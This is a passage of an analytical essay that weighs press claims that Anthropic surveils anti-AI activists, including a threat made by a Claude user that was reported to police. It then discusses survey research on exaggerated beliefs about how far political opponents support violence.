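Boguslaw's article appeared in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect on 9 September 2026. Krištopaitytė (2026) spread the story the next day on the news site Cybernews, in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, writing that the company lists activism as a "global threat". Anthropic had not answered the magazine's request for comment. It later rejected the article's headline and approach, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*, an Italian report that paraphrases its reply.

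| Claim | Evidence | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| It watches protests near its staff | A security manager described how it did so | Ordinary physical security, like that of any large company |
| It treats activism as a threat | A job advertisement lists activism alongside terrorism and crime | Did not dispute the wording; activism is one of many categories of risk |
| It tracks individuals and reports some to the police | Its own statement to The Wall Street Journal in July | Confirmed, for threats against staff |
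| It is building a "pre-crime" system | A manager spoke of "predictive and preventative" work | Denies building a predictive system to surveil activists, and denies ever saying so |

The first claim rests on an interview with Anthropic's security managers and the head of Samdesk, which sells alerts about unfolding events. In the case they described, organisers brought a protest forward while an Anthropic executive was in the same city. Samdesk gave about an hour's warning, and the security team took the executive to a hotel by another route and through a service entrance. Many companies would do the same, and nothing in the account suggests that it harmed the protesters. The job advertisement is more troubling, because the person hired would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" the threats it lists. A reader could reasonably take this to include investigating activists who have threatened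 nobody.

The term "pre-crime" is Boguslaw's, taken from a Philip K. Dick story about arresting people for future murders. Boguslaw describes only one report to the police in detail. A user of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, told it that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic informed the San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. The police did not arrest the man, who later said he had been joking. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* dates the messages to 14 August 2026 and the police report to five days later, but Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* dates the call to the police to 2025.

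This man made what looked like a threat, and no account identifies him as an activist. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that Anthropic monitors protests and tracks people it considers threatening, but not the claim that it reports peaceful campaigners to the police. Anthropic's denial is also unverified, because no outsider has examined the list of people it tracks.

The security case for such monitoring is strong. The suspect in the attack on Altman's house had spoken months earlier about killing executives. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that following people over time lets it notice when their behaviour escalates, and the newspaper reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people behind incidents the company took to the police. AI companies also "face significant liability" if they do not report a threat and a crime follows,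 according to Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor quoted by Common Dreams.

Goldman also makes the main counterargument, that the more hated the companies become, the more pressure they face to report people the police should never have heard of. A company has an interest in how the public sees its critics, which the police should not share. A campaigner who learns that a company's security team has a file on her cannot vote that team out or demand to see the file. Campaigners who already distrust the companies may stop sharing information with them, including warnings about dangerous people in their own groups. Veilleux-Lepage's advice that governments should not treat opposition to AI as extremism applies here too.

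The refusal to hand over the messages protected a user's privacy, but the police had to judge a possible murder threat without reading it, and the man had no chance to point out the context. A better rule would require the company to give police the threatening messages and nothing else, since a company that reports someone should be willing to show its evidence. Anthropic could also keep files only on people who have threatened or harmed someone, delete the files after a fixed period, and let the outside evaluators it has promised to admit check that it does both.

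### False beliefs about violent opponents

People may support violence partly because they think the other side already does. In experiments and surveys of 4,741 Americans published in 2022, Joseph Mernyk, Sophia Pink, James Druckman and Robb Willer asked Democrats and Republicans how much members of the other party supported violence and would take part in it. The guesses were 245% to 442% higher than the averages those members reported for themselves, or roughly 3.5 to 5.4 times as high.

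The researchers then told some participants, chosen at random, the true figures. This reduced participants' own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part by 44% in another, and some of the effect on support remained about a month later. Random assignment makes careless answers an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the starting levels were low, so these large percentage falls were small changes in points. The experiments also measured only attitudes, and someone close to an attack may care little about what the average opponent thinks.

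No one has asked campaigners and AI company staff what they believe about each other, and both groups have reasons to overestimate the other's hostility. Employees who have had to hide their badges may think of campaigners as would-be killers, though The Soufan Center found that threats were a small fraction of online discussion about data centres. Campaigners who read "pre-crime" in a headline may believe the companies want them arrested. PauseAI and Anthropic could jointly commission a survey that asks their members and staff about specific acts, and publish the results for both groups.

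A lone attacker may expect admirers more than he fears opponents, so a correction aimed at would-be attackers would have to address their beliefs about admirers rather than opponents. Reporters could mislead the next attacker about how many people would admire him if they repeat poll figures like Emerson College's on the killing of Brian Thompson without checking for careless answers.
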